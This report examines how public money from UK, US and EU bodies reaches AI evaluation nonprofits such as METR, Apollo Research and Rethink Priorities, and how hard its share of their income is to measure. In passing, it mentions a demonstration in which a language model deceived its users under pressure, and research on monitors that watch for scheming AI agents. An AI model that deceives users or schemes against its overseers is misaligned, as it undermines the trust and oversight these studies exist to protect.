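# Government contracts and grants to AI evaluation and research nonprofits with effective altruist origins

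## How public money reaches these organizations and how to measure it

Since 2023, governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union have paid a small group of nonprofits to test AI models and research ways of making them safe. Tests of what a model can do or tends to do are called evaluations. Governments mostly buy evaluations of danger, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen or whether it deceives the people supervising it. The main public bodies involved are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST; and the European Commission.

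The recipients do different kinds of work. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete unaided, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Redwood Research looks for ways to keep an untrustworthy model under control. The Center for AI Safety combines research with public advocacy, while Rethink Priorities is a think tank with a survey team. SecureBio builds tests of models' biological knowledge, FAR.AI tests models' safeguards for weaknesses, SaferAI grades AI companies' risk management, and GovAI studies AI policy. All of them started with philanthropic funding, most of it from a few donors close to the effective altruism movement. Governments have since become customers and funders too. How much this has reduced the organizations' dependence on those donors depends on what share of their funding comes from governments, which is easy to get wrong.

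### Effective altruist origin

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010 and focused at first on global poverty, but many members later came to rank catastrophes from advanced AI among the most pressing problems. This report uses "effective altruist origin" to mean only that an organization's early funding came mainly from Open Philanthropy or from allied donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of these organizations reject the effective altruist label, and their recent hires may have no tie to the movement.

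Early funding is a better criterion than belief because it leaves records. The main donor is clearly linked to the movement. The Associated Press listed AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes Open Philanthropy had supported, in an interview with the donor Cari Tuna that The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran. The records are incomplete, though, because donors do not publish every grant, and people could disagree about whether "mainly" applies to an organization that began with mixed funding.

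### The donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name reflected a move from one main philanthropic partner to several, but according to its *Who We Are*, Good Ventures is still the most significant partner, and Coefficient's employees act as Good Ventures' outsourced foundation staff.

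Coefficient Giving now counts over $8 billion in grants since 2014, more than 6,000 of them, across 14 funds. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put giving for all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, more than 50% up on the year before. (The press release of November 2025 had a lifetime total of only "more than $4 billion". A year or so of giving at the 2025 rate does not close that gap, so the two totals probably count different things.)

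Growth is steeper for AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. These figures are commitments, which often cover several years. For example, the $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, covers three years.

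The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Outside evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, assess the applications. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, in three tracks but on behalf of a single funder. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

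Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs its own funds. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organization directed over $50 million in 2025. Its public fund's grantees that year included groups that evaluate AI systems.

A digest from the summer of 2026, *ai safety funder bulletin*, lists these donors alongside eight others. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Uncorrected, the figures total roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025, of which Coefficient gave about $400 million, or a little over 70%. (Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a somewhat different set of grants.) A nonprofit in this field that wanted to replace Coefficient's money with other philanthropic funding would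 have had few alternatives.

### Contracts, grants and secondments

Governments have three main ways of supporting such an organization. With a contract, an agency buys something it has specified, such as a set of tests on a new model, and pays on delivery or for time worked. Suppliers usually compete for the work, but an agency can make a direct award, which means choosing a supplier without competition. With a grant, the agency supports work that the recipient has proposed, and the results normally go to the public. With a secondment, a staff member works temporarily at another institution, and the home employer, the host or both pay the salary.

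Contracts are the easiest funding to trace. British departments publish award notices on the government's procurement portals and monthly lists of payments above £25,000. The USAspending database lists American federal awards, and the European Commission announces its larger contracts in the EU's tender journal. Grants appear in funders' announcements and grant registers, often with a total and a duration but no payment schedule. The only financial record of a secondment may be a line in an annual report.

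Missing paperwork is only part of the difficulty with secondments. When a nonprofit lends a researcher to a ministry for a year, an outsider can't tell who is paying the salary. The nonprofit gains public income only if the ministry reimburses it. If the nonprofit goes on paying the researcher itself, philanthropy is in effect subsidizing the state, and if the ministry puts the researcher on its own payroll, nothing passes through the nonprofit's books.

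### Why the government grants line is too low

American charities report their income each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, which is public. Line 1e of Part VIII shows government grants, but for organizations that sell tests to governments, that figure can be far too low as a measure of public money.

The reason is that the IRS tells filers to sort government payments by who benefits, regardless of whether the agreement is called a "grant" or a "contract". A payment goes on line 1e if its primary purpose is to let the nonprofit serve the public, with only an indirect and insubstantial benefit to the agency. A payment for something that directly serves the agency goes on line 2, program service revenue, together with tuition fees, concert tickets and payments from private customers. In the IRS's example, a medical clinic reports an agency's payment on line 1e if it is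 for vaccinating the general public, and on line 2 if it is for vaccinating the agency's own employees.

Payments for AI testing and research can be either program service revenue or contributions. An agency that commissions a private report on whether a model can help with biological weapons is buying a service for itself, so the fee is program service revenue. A grant for alignment research that the recipient will publish looks like a line 1e contribution. Tax Stringer, a New York accountants' magazine, discusses a similar case in which a research organization makes a specific product at the government's request, and the government could have hired a for-profit firm instead. That payment counts as gross receipts, not as a grant. The classification also affects the public support test, which a charity uses to show that its support is broad enough to avoid the stricter status of a private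 foundation. If an agency pays for a benchmark, uses it first, and then releases it to everyone, two careful accountants could put the payment on different lines.

Line 1e covers grants from foreign governments as well as American ones, so a Californian nonprofit can report a British government grant there without identifying it as British.

Adding up lines on Form 990 does not reliably give a nonprofit's total government support. Nonprofit Open Data Collective's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2026), a submission to the IRS from charities, data platforms and scholars, traces the difficulty to changes made to the form in 2008. Since then, government contracts have shared line 2 with private fees, and no entry gives total government support or lets a reader compute it from the others. The signatories add that many nonprofits have trouble telling government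 grants from contracts, so some returns are probably wrong as well as incomplete. They want a dedicated line for government reimbursements and contracts.

On 23 April 2026 the Treasury announced that the IRS would revise Form 990 to show government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship more clearly (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*). Fiscal sponsorship matters because young research groups often operate inside an established charity, and their income then appears on the sponsor's return rather than one of their own. The Treasury has not specified the new questions, according to EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026), and proposed regulations are to come first. For the years since 2023, the practical method is to take line 1e and the entries on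 line 2, where filers list their five largest sources, and check both against the award databases.

The IRS does not let filers count donated services as revenue, so a researcher whom another institution lends for free adds nothing to the income reported on the return, however valuable the help.

British accounts have different gaps. Registered charities of any size publish their income, though some break it down in more detail than others. A small company, even a nonprofit one, can file a balance sheet without an income statement, in which case its accounts show no total income to compare with the public money it receives.

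### Ceiling, obligation and payment

Headlines about a government contract usually give its ceiling, the most the government can spend under it. The ceiling may include optional extensions that the agency never takes up, and on a contract with several suppliers it may be the limit for all of them together. In the United States, the agency places orders under the contract and legally commits money to each one. This commitment, called an obligation, is usually well below the ceiling. The agency pays after the supplier has done the work and sent an invoice.

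Suppose an organization with an annual income of £4 million wins a contract with a ceiling of £3 million over three years. The agency orders little in the first year, and the organization invoices £0.3 million, which is part of the £4 million. The public share, meaning income from governments in a year divided by the organization's total income in that year, is £0.3 million over £4 million, or 7.5%. Dividing the whole ceiling by annual income gives 75%, which wrongly suggests that the organization depends mainly on government money. Spreading the ceiling evenly over three years gives 25%, which is closer but still more than three times too high.

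Payment figures can also mislead when several organizations work together. The lead partner may receive the whole sum and pass half of it on. Its accounts might then show twice as much public income as it keeps for its own staff, and a tally that also included the partners' income would count the half passed on twice.

### The public share and its denominator

An organization's public income can rise while the public share of its total income falls. In a second invented example, an organization's public income doubles from £0.2 million to £0.4 million while its total income grows from £2 million to £8 million. The public share falls from 10% to 5% because only £0.2 million of the extra £6 million came from the state. The director can truthfully tell a minister that government support has doubled, even though a critic would be right to reply that the organization now relies more on private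 donors.

Something like this is likely in AI safety, given how fast the main donor has expanded. The Epoch AI renewal is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave the group in the previous four years. Coefficient also encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, with more computing power and higher salaries. A government contract that made up a fifth of a grantee's income in 2024 could make up a twentieth by 2027, even if the government did not reduce it.

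Timing also distorts the public share of revenue. Under the accounting standard that the IRS accepts for Form 990, an organization records a multi-year grant at its present value as revenue in the first year. Suppose a foundation promises $9 million over three years, and a government pays $0.5 million in each of them. Ignoring the discount for later payments, the public share is about 5% in the first year and 100% in the next two, but about 14% over all three. For an organization with large multi-year grants, the share over the whole grant period is more informative than the share in any single return.

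### Three meanings of diversification

When an organization says that it has diversified its funding, it may mean that it has more funders, that its largest funder provides a smaller share, or that it could survive that funder's withdrawal. One of these can be true without the others. For example, suppose the income of the organization that grew from £2 million to £8 million broke down as follows.

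| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | £1.5m | £6.4m |
| Government agencies | £0.2m (one agency) | £0.4m (two agencies) |
| Other donors | £0.3m (one donor) | £1.2m (two donors) |
| Number of funders | 3 | 5 |
| Largest donor's share | 75% | 80% |
| Income left if the largest donor withdraws | £0.5m | £1.6m |

The organization has more funders than before, but its largest donor now provides a larger share of its money. Without that donor, the remaining £1.6 million would cover only a fifth of the new budget but four fifths of the old one, so the organization might continue at close to its former size if it were willing to dismiss most of its staff. Its reserves would give it time to make those cuts. But contract income pays for particular tests, and it may stop if the organization loses the philanthropic money that kept the testers employed.

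Counting funders can also mislead in this field, because different funders may draw on the same fortunes. Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker, started with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. A nonprofit with grants from Lightcone Commons, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient has three funders, but their money comes mostly from two fortunes.

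Funding from Tallinn and Moskovitz may also rise and fall together. Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that both have a great deal riding on AI valuations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. New donors may be similarly exposed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic's listing had taken place by late November.

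The best argument that public money matters more than its share suggests is that a ministry's budget does not fall with an AI company's stock price. A modest contract could therefore still be there in a year when several philanthropists cut back at once. This protection is only partial, because governments change their priorities. Chen was also told that some Anthropic employees expect an AI slowdown to bring down the wider economy, which would squeeze public budgets too. And a contract helps an organization through such a year only if it is large enough to keep paying the people who do the work.

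## The first research partners of the UK taskforce: METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety

Four of these organizations became partners of the British government in 2023, as Britain prepared to host an international summit on AI safety that November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, whose work later passed to AISI. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI models. Hogarth hired more and sought help from outside groups that already knew how to test such models.

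### The partnerships of 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named its first partners on 7 September. One was ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and now the separate nonprofit METR. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Its role was to assess risks just beyond the current frontier in time for the summit.

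The taskforce said only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood Research's team, and with researchers at the think tank RAND, on the same agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, and his team would have more of a liaison role, helping the taskforce work with the wider scientific community before the summit.

Apollo Research joined later. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its work with Apollo on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and said it had 11 partners. Apollo also built a demonstration for the summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its users.

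Hogarth disclosed no payment to any of the four in either report, and the wording of the announcements is little help in telling whether they were paid. *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (IT Security Guru, 2023), a notice from that October, uses the word "contracts" for three newer partners, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, but describes the taskforce as "working with" ARC Evals. That difference doesn't show that ARC Evals worked for free. Hogarth's first report described the work with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, as "a deep collaboration" without mentioning money, but eleven days later Trail of Bits began a six-week contract worth £406,100, according to Contracts Finder (2023), a government procurement portal. Contracts Finder also lists a direct award of £487,325 to Faculty, an AI company, for two months of work.

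Those two awards suggest what the taskforce was willing to pay for a few weeks of specialist help. A payment like the one to Trail of Bits, about $500,000 at the time, would have mattered a good deal to a young nonprofit. The taskforce had no separate accounts that might show such a payment, because its spending went through DSIT's.

The partnership announcements give no figures from which to calculate the share of Redwood Research's or the Center for AI Safety's income that came from government. Their tax returns give total income but need not identify a British payment, so that share is unknown. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of both, but their current largest donors are hard to identify because the public version of a charity's Form 990 leaves out donors' names.

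By September 2023 the taskforce's research team included former staff of Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The state paid these researchers salaries, but none of that money reached their former employers.

### METR's income

METR says it is funded by donations and that its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving is not among its listed supporters, so METR's effective altruist origin is the least clear of the four, though some of its supporters are close allies of the movement.

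AISI appears on the same list, between the foundations and the pooled funds, so METR has received British public money at some point and regards it as a donation or something close to one. METR does not give the amount or the year.

METR had revenue of $13,639,155 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its Form 990. Contributions made up 99.7% of this and investment income the rest. A fee for tests that AISI wanted for its own use would normally count as program service revenue, which was zero, so either AISI paid no such fee in 2024 or METR treated the payment as a grant. ProPublica's summary does not separate government grants from other contributions, so the government's share of METR's revenue can't be calculated from it.

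METR's other known public income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, technical assistance on loss-of-control risks. METR calls this "a small part" of its income. Such a fee would also normally be program service revenue, so the zero for 2024 suggests that the payments started later. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* describes a Commission tender with a €1.8 million portion for loss-of-control risks, but METR does not say whether its contract is part of that tender.

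A full breakdown may never appear. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the kinds of information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself.

The 2024 return also shows how much a government would have to pay to make a real difference to METR's finances. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate. Some of that money may have been meant for later years, if donors made multi-year grants that METR had to record at once. A contract the size of Trail of Bits' would have covered about three weeks of METR's spending.

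### Apollo Research's income

Apollo Research clearly has effective altruist origins. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700. In its launch announcement, Apollo estimated that it was still $1.4 million short for its first year and said that Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor.

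A year later Apollo Research (2024) confirmed that AISI had contracted it to build evaluations of models' ability to deceive. By then it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts, one of which was presumably AISI's. Apollo did not publish the value of either contract.

The contract in question may be a British direct award to Rethink Priorities for "creating suites of tasks ('evals')" to evaluate AI systems, listed on Contracts Finder (2024). The work ran from 8 January to 29 March 2024. An extension raised the contract's value by half, from £155,011.76 to £232,517.64. A notice on Find a Tender, another government portal, may concern the same contract. In it, officials justified the lack of competition by saying that, for technical reasons, only Rethink Priorities could supply the services.

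The notice on Contracts Finder does not mention Apollo, but the contract was probably for Apollo's work. The description fits Apollo's specialty, building evaluations, and other funders paid Apollo through its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. For example, a grantmaker's accounts on the site Siviq list the recipient of one grant as "Rethink Priorities (fiscal Sponsor of Apollo Research)". However, Rethink Priorities also had its own staff and projects, so the contract could have been for one of those.

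If all of the money was for Apollo, Apollo would have received about $295,000, a little under a fifth of Open Philanthropy's startup grant and 8% of the two grants together. That is a useful sum for three months of work, but the public share of Apollo's income is hard to estimate from it because Apollo has not published its total income and Open Philanthropy was only one of its donors.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) suggests that contracts had not solved its funding problem. Apollo reported income from foundations and from commercial contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies, and it had enough money to operate for about nine months. But it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending so much time on fundraising that their technical and management work suffered.

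### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Apollo eventually sought larger sums from investors. In late 2024 it obtained US nonprofit status for a new entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, and planned to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, early the next year. But in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was moving from its fiscal sponsor to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

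Apollo said it made the change because demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It also wanted to sell software that monitors AI agents, starting with coding agents. The venture capital firm 50Y led the first investment round, whose size Apollo did not disclose. Philanthropy would continue to fund part of the governance work and some of the research.

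When Apollo moved its donor-funded work from a nonprofit to a new company, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo said it had told foundations all along that such a change was possible. It had not decided the nonprofit's future, but said the remaining funds would go to work in line with the nonprofit's mission, such as building up the field of evaluations.

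Apollo also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's advisers. Mission directors hold one of the three current seats and will hold two if the board grows to six, so they cannot outvote the other directors.

The change makes Apollo less dependent on donors, regardless of what governments do. It also makes it harder to measure the share of Apollo's income that comes from governments. Money raised by selling shares is not revenue, so it counts toward neither government income nor total income, and a private American company does not have to file a Form 990 or publish its accounts. Unless Apollo or its government customers disclose the sums, outsiders may know less about its government income than they would if it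 were a nonprofit.

### Taking money from the companies under test

Apollo and METR both test models from the leading AI companies, but they have opposite policies on being paid for it.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that part of its role is to assess the companies' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments are becoming more complex and more dependent on the details of how a company trained its model. Few outsiders can check METR's verdict themselves, so most have to trust it, and they would have less reason to do so if the company had paid for it.

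Because METR refuses the money, donors have to pay its salaries, which took up about half of its spending in 2024. Barnes points out that METR has to compete for staff with the AI companies. The donors are in effect subsidizing a service to some of the richest companies in the world.

The policy also leaves METR dependent on the companies for access to their models, sometimes before release, and for what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning that the companies let it run their models without charge. METR discloses this but does not put a value on it. A company that disliked METR's findings could make the next assessment much more difficult, even though it couldn't cut METR's budget.

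Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in older industries, and says it generally asks for fair market value. It refuses work if payment depends on the result. It does not take other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in such an organization do not take part in testing it. Apollo presents charging as the right approach until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

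A fixed fee at a market price prevents a company from directly rewarding a good result or passing off a gift as a payment, but the evaluator can still hope to be hired again. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its next deal to a competitor. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one as a customer may struggle to replace it.

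Apollo's ties to these companies are also becoming closer. In November 2026 Apollo reported on a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months working across training, evaluation and internal deployment at OpenAI. Evaluators with such access can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss, but they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. The monitoring software adds another commercial interest, because Apollo is offering it first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which may include companies it evaluates. Apollo's published norms cover grants and investments from such companies but do not mention product sales.

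METR's policy is more convincing for a public verdict on whether a company's model is safe, where trust matters most. Apollo's makes more sense for private work that helps a company fix problems before release, since a charity has no obvious reason to pay for it.

### Taking money from governments

METR does accept money from governments, and there is a good argument for treating them differently from AI companies. A company that pays for a test of its own model wants the model to pass, while a government usually wants to know about someone else's product and is worse off if the evaluator misleads it. Hogarth made a similar point in 2023, writing that AI companies risked "marking their own homework" without neutral third parties to develop evaluations.

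But governments are not always neutral. A ministry trying to attract investment from an AI company may not welcome a report that the company's new model is dangerous. An agency whose budget depends on public concern about AI may prefer alarming results. And when a government uses a model itself, for instance in its armed forces, testing the model also tests the government's decision to buy it.

Pressure from a government customer would probably affect which topics an evaluator studies more than the results of individual tests. If officials pay for tests of biological and cyber risks but not for research on deception, an evaluator that relies on them will gradually move its staff to biology and cybersecurity. Even if it runs every test honestly, the public will learn less about deception. METR says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research directions it finds most promising,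 which is as good a reason to limit government money as company money.

Evaluators also advise the governments that pay them. In 2024, while earning income from commercial contracts, Apollo took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for AI companies. It had also responded to consultations by the American standards agency NIST, Singapore and the United Nations. One of its goals was to make "white-box" evaluations, which examine a model's internal workings, "eventually required". Apollo may well be right that they should be, but officials who take its advice have to bear in mind that an organization that sells evaluations would gain from such a rule.

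The field is also small, so the same people can have ties to both the buyer and the supplier. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC, was on the taskforce's advisory board when it chose ARC's evaluations team as a partner. Hogarth's report says that all appointments would comply with DSIT's conflict of interest policy, but not whether the board had any part in choosing partners.

Philanthropic funding has conflicts of interest too. If Austin Chen is right that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a large financial stake in AI valuations, some of the funding for independent evaluations comes from people who would lose money if AI companies did badly. METR's rule on donations, as stated on its donation page, covers the companies' employees but not their investors. Government funding would help offset these conflicts.

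These conflicts matter more when the payment makes up a larger share of the evaluator's income. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a ministry can turn down an unreasonable request, but one that gets 60% would have to consider layoffs before refusing. The payments visible so far are small, so they pose little threat to the evaluators' independence but are also a poor replacement for philanthropy.

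### The AI Safety Fund

Some of these organizations have also diversified their income through the AI Safety Fund, which pools corporate and philanthropic money. It began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, together with Tallinn and three foundations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

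Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that share more than $5 million. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals. Apollo's grant is for monitors that use only an AI agent's visible behavior to look for signs of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own goals. FAR.AI is to measure a gap between safety and attackers' abilities in language models, and SecureBio is to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The other recipients include several universities and Faculty, the company that had worked for the British taskforce.

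The Forum did not publish the individual amounts. The average is a little over $450,000, so if Apollo received close to that, its grant was larger than the British contract with Rethink Priorities.

The grant is slightly awkward for Apollo because it does not accept separate grants from organizations it evaluates, and it has tested models for OpenAI, one of the fund's backers. Apollo could reply that the fund is a different organization and that no single company decides who gets the money. That reply was stronger when an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which the AI companies founded, took over the management.

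Some of the fund's backers already support evaluators in other ways. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation fund METR directly, and Tallinn funds evaluators through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The companies' contributions are new, but they may not last. This round committed about half of the original $10 million, an earlier group of grantees had already received some of it, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined research projects.

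## UK testing contracts: Rethink Priorities and smaller suppliers

After the November 2023 summit, AISI began buying evaluations from a wider range of suppliers. Its largest known contract with a nonprofit with effective altruist origins is with Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of the think tank that Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018. The contract dates from 1 July 2025 and is worth £5 million in total, more than twenty times as much as the 2024 contract that probably paid for Apollo Research's work.

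### The contract of July 2025

AISI wanted a partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to the official award notice, Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Cyber capabilities are a model's skills at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and autonomous capabilities let a model pursue long tasks without human help.

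AISI bought the work through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that others can apply to join at any time. A department that uses the list invites suppliers on it to bid and does not have to advertise the contract to everyone else. This is why DSIT's notice classed the contract as awarded without a published call for competition but also recorded 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Rethink Priorities therefore had 17 rivals for this contract, whereas it had none for the direct award of early 2024.

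DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider benefits such as jobs and training) 10%. Under a common scoring formula, the cheapest bid gets all 20 points for price and a bid at twice that price gets 10. The more expensive bidder could make up the difference by scoring about 14 percentage points higher on quality. DSIT did not publish its formula, but under any formula the 20% weight limits how much a nonprofit with generous donors could gain by bidding below cost. Rethink Priorities probably won mainly on the quality of its proposal.

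According to the notice, DSIT initially estimated the contract's total value at £2.5 million but awarded it at £5 million. DSIT did not explain the doubling. Officials may have found more money after seeing the bids, or they may have left room for extra work later, though this is a little less likely because the notice lists no optional extensions.

The £5 million is best treated as a ceiling, and the £2.5 million as a rough guide to what AISI first planned to spend. The notice gives no end date, so it is unclear how many years the money covers.

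### An earlier contract and its subcontractor

In a smaller contract from December 2024, DSIT ordered a set of "capture the flag" evaluations from Rethink Priorities' American organization. In these exercises, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that it succeeded. AISI wanted private tests, presumably so that models could not learn the answers from the internet during training.

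Contracts Finder (2025) lists this contract at £545,000, but DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), the order form signed by both sides, gives estimated first-year charges of £817,500. The lower figure probably covers only the initial four months, without the possible two-month extension. At £136,250 a month, four months cost £545,000 and six cost £817,500.

The value of Rethink Priorities' first contract with AISI had also grown by half. Under the procurement rules of the time, a department could in some circumstances add up to half of a contract's original value without a new competition. Initial award values may therefore understate what suppliers eventually earned, while ceilings usually overstate it.

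The order form also shows that the income was insecure. Delays in signing had pushed part of the work into the next financial year, for which DSIT had no confirmed budget. The department added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice. Missing two agreed deliverables in one month would count as a critical failure by Rethink Priorities. AISI apparently did not end the contract early, since Contracts Finder gives an end date of 30 September. Still, a team that hired staff for this work in December could not be sure of paying them in April. A three-year philanthropic grant is much more secure, even if the donor's fortune depends on AI companies.

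The form lists Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor, so at least some of the contract paid for work outside Rethink Priorities. Under the government's standard terms, a key subcontractor is broadly one with a critical role or a substantial share of the price. The form does not show how the two organizations divided the money, and DSIT redacted the names of the key staff.

### Who does the work

The July 2025 notice does not name a team or any subcontractors. It states that DSIT awarded the contract to a single supplier rather than a group, but a single supplier can still subcontract work.

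Rethink Priorities' own departments are unlikely to handle the work, since they study global health, animal welfare, public opinion and philosophical questions such as whether AI could be conscious. The organization's new AI Strategy team seems a closer fit, but its *2026 Funding Opportunities* estimates the team's 2025 expenses at only $25,000.

The UK testing work more likely belongs to Rethink Priorities' Special Projects program, through which it acts as fiscal sponsor to Apollo and other groups and handles their finances and hiring.

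Davis and colleagues profile seven sponsored groups in *Rethink Priorities* (2025), a post about the organization's results and plans. Apollo is the only one that specializes in evaluating models for dangerous behavior. Truthful AI does technical research on deception and misalignment in language models, and the others mostly train people, study policy or build forecasting tools.

Apollo is one candidate because it was based in London, had built evaluations for AISI before, and was still under Rethink Priorities' sponsorship when DSIT signed the contract. But Apollo is known for work on deception, not hacking, and it moved to a new company only about six months later. If the contract was for Apollo's work, either DSIT would have had to transfer it to the new company, or Rethink Priorities UK would have had to keep it and pay Apollo as a subcontractor. Apollo mentioned neither arrangement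 when it announced the move.

Crystal Peak is another candidate, at least for the cyber work, because it had just helped with AISI's capture-the-flag tests. Rethink Priorities could also have hired a new team for the contract. If the order form follows the same template as the one from December 2024, it would name any key subcontractor and give the contract's length.

Davis and colleagues list eight sponsored projects and "1 service-based contract" in their figures for Special Projects. That contract could be the AISI contract. But Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* counts nine initiatives that the program supported, so the contract may simply be with a ninth group that buys administrative services without being sponsored.

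### The contract and Rethink Priorities' budget

Rethink Priorities' core budget for 2026 is $7.5 million, assuming no growth. At the July 2025 exchange rate, £5 million was about $6.9 million, or 92% of that budget. However, the contract may last several years, and the budget covers only one.

The budget also almost certainly excludes the contract. Davis and colleagues say the core budget leaves out Special Projects, which pays for itself, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that was about to become independent. No department listed in the budget does the kind of work described in the award notice. Davis and colleagues never mention the contract in the post, and they mention AISI only as one of the places where consultants found jobs with help from a sponsored group.

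A better comparison is with all the money that passes through Rethink Priorities. Its listed departments and core operations expected to spend $5.75 million in 2025, and its sponsored projects $7.7 million. The total is about $13.4 million, excluding IAPS and a few internal teams. If AISI spent the full £5 million evenly over two years, the contract would bring in about $3.4 million a year, or roughly a quarter of that total. If it spent only £2.5 million over three years, the share would be under a tenth. These are shares of spending, not income, and they would be somewhat lower if the $13.4 million did not already include the contract's costs. Even so, the contract could make the British government one of the larger sources of money passing through the organization.

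Rethink Priorities itself might keep only a small share of the contract's value. Its Special Projects program covers its costs with fees from the projects it supports. In 2025 it expected operating costs of $650,000 on project spending of $7.7 million, or about 8%. If a sponsored team did all of AISI's work and paid fees at that rate, Rethink Priorities would keep around £420,000 of the £5 million and the team would receive the rest. The contract would then mainly diversify the team's income, with very little effect on the funding of Rethink Priorities' own researchers.

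Rethink Priorities also can't use money for cyber evaluations to cover shortfalls elsewhere in the organization. If donors stopped funding animal welfare research, for example, AISI's contract would not pay those researchers' salaries. Most of Rethink Priorities' funding is already tied to particular projects or causes, and Davis and colleagues say it most needs unrestricted money.

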